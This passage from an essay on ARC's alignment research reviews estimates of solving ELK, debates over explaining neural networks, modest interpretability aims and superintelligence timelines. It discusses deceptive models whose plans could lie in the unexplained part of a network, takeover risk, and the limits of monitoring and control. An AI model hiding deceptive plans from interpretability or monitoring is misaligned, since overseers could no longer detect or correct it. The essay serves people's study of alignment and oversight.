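Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that current alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presented ARC's work as the most promising single backup plan. The plan requires that good explanations exist, which he thought very likely, and that they can be found without too much more work than it took to train the network. He saw some reason for optimism in the history of mathematics, but put the odds of finding them at less than even.

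| Who | When | Claim | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | December 2021 | A worst-case solution to ELK is possible | About 50% |
| Xu | April 2022 | ARC will solve the whole of ELK in the worst case | Perhaps 1 in 3 |
| ARC staff, according to Matolcsi | By January 2025 | The ambitious plan will succeed | 10–20% |
| Matolcsi | 2025 | The ambitious plan will succeed | About 0% |
| Christiano | August 2026 | Finding good explanations of networks is tractable | Below 50% |
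| Christiano | August 2026 | ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete | About 10% |

These numbers are about different questions, so they do not show a steady loss of confidence. In 2021 Christiano was asking whether a solution existed, and in 2026 whether ARC would reach its goals in time. Those goals are also demanding, and include explaining trained models automatically, handling real data and answering questions that cannot be answered by random testing. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which he considered exceptional for such a small group.

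He also thought that if the plan was going to fail, there was a significant probability that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. AlgZoo is an obvious place to look for evidence. One commenter claimed to have already explained its 432-parameter network, with an account of the network's accuracy that matched random testing to six decimal places. A prediction made without using the test results would normally differ from them slightly by chance, so a match this close suggests that the method sorted the observed errors instead of predicting them.

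Chess may provide a later test. Christiano suggested starting with games in which both sides move at random, where an estimator would have to calculate White's chances from a given position. The next step would be to explain why the output of a small network that evaluates positions correlates with the winner. He thought success would be about halfway to explaining a language model.

In reply to Matolcsi's posts, Hilton made a narrower case for the work. He thought the objections about false alarms, estimates lost in noise and empirical regularities were the most serious, but he saw anomaly detection and rare-event estimation mainly as proofs of concept that ARC might revise. He thought a formal theory of explanations that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would very probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network's internals would be.

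Matolcsi replied that even this theory would have to deal with facts learned from data. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He still preferred to work out what an explanation is before spending much effort on brute facts. ARC has roughly followed that order, so its results so far do little to address Matolcsi's biggest concern.

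### More modest aims

Many interpretability researchers have stopped aiming for a complete explanation of models. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to think his field had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a medium-sized one. He thinks models are too complex and messy for anyone to guarantee that they are not deceptive, but that understanding even 90% of what a model does would help people test it, monitor it and investigate incidents. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Nanda doesn't expect interpretability or any other current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he thinks interpretability is worth the investment if it helps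 with earlier systems.

A partial explanation is worth much less to ARC, because a deceptive model's plan could be in the 10% that nobody understands, and ARC's worst-case method requires assuming that it is. Christiano said he understood why people had chosen more pragmatic aims, since both ARC's plan and ambitious interpretability are extremely hard. Matolcsi thought that ARC deserved credit for having a big plan, even if it was hopeless, and that its results should otherwise be judged by the standards of ordinary interpretability research. On that view, the algorithms for random networks and the study of small trained ones are respectable work whether or not ELK is solved.

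In Patel's interview in November 2026, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if AI companies did not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. The timing is a serious problem for ARC, because a year may be barely enough for it to find out whether its approach is failing.

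Christiano expected fixing faulty rewards and building better graders to help with the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while improving rapidly. In August he had warned that people might not understand such solutions quickly enough to trust them.
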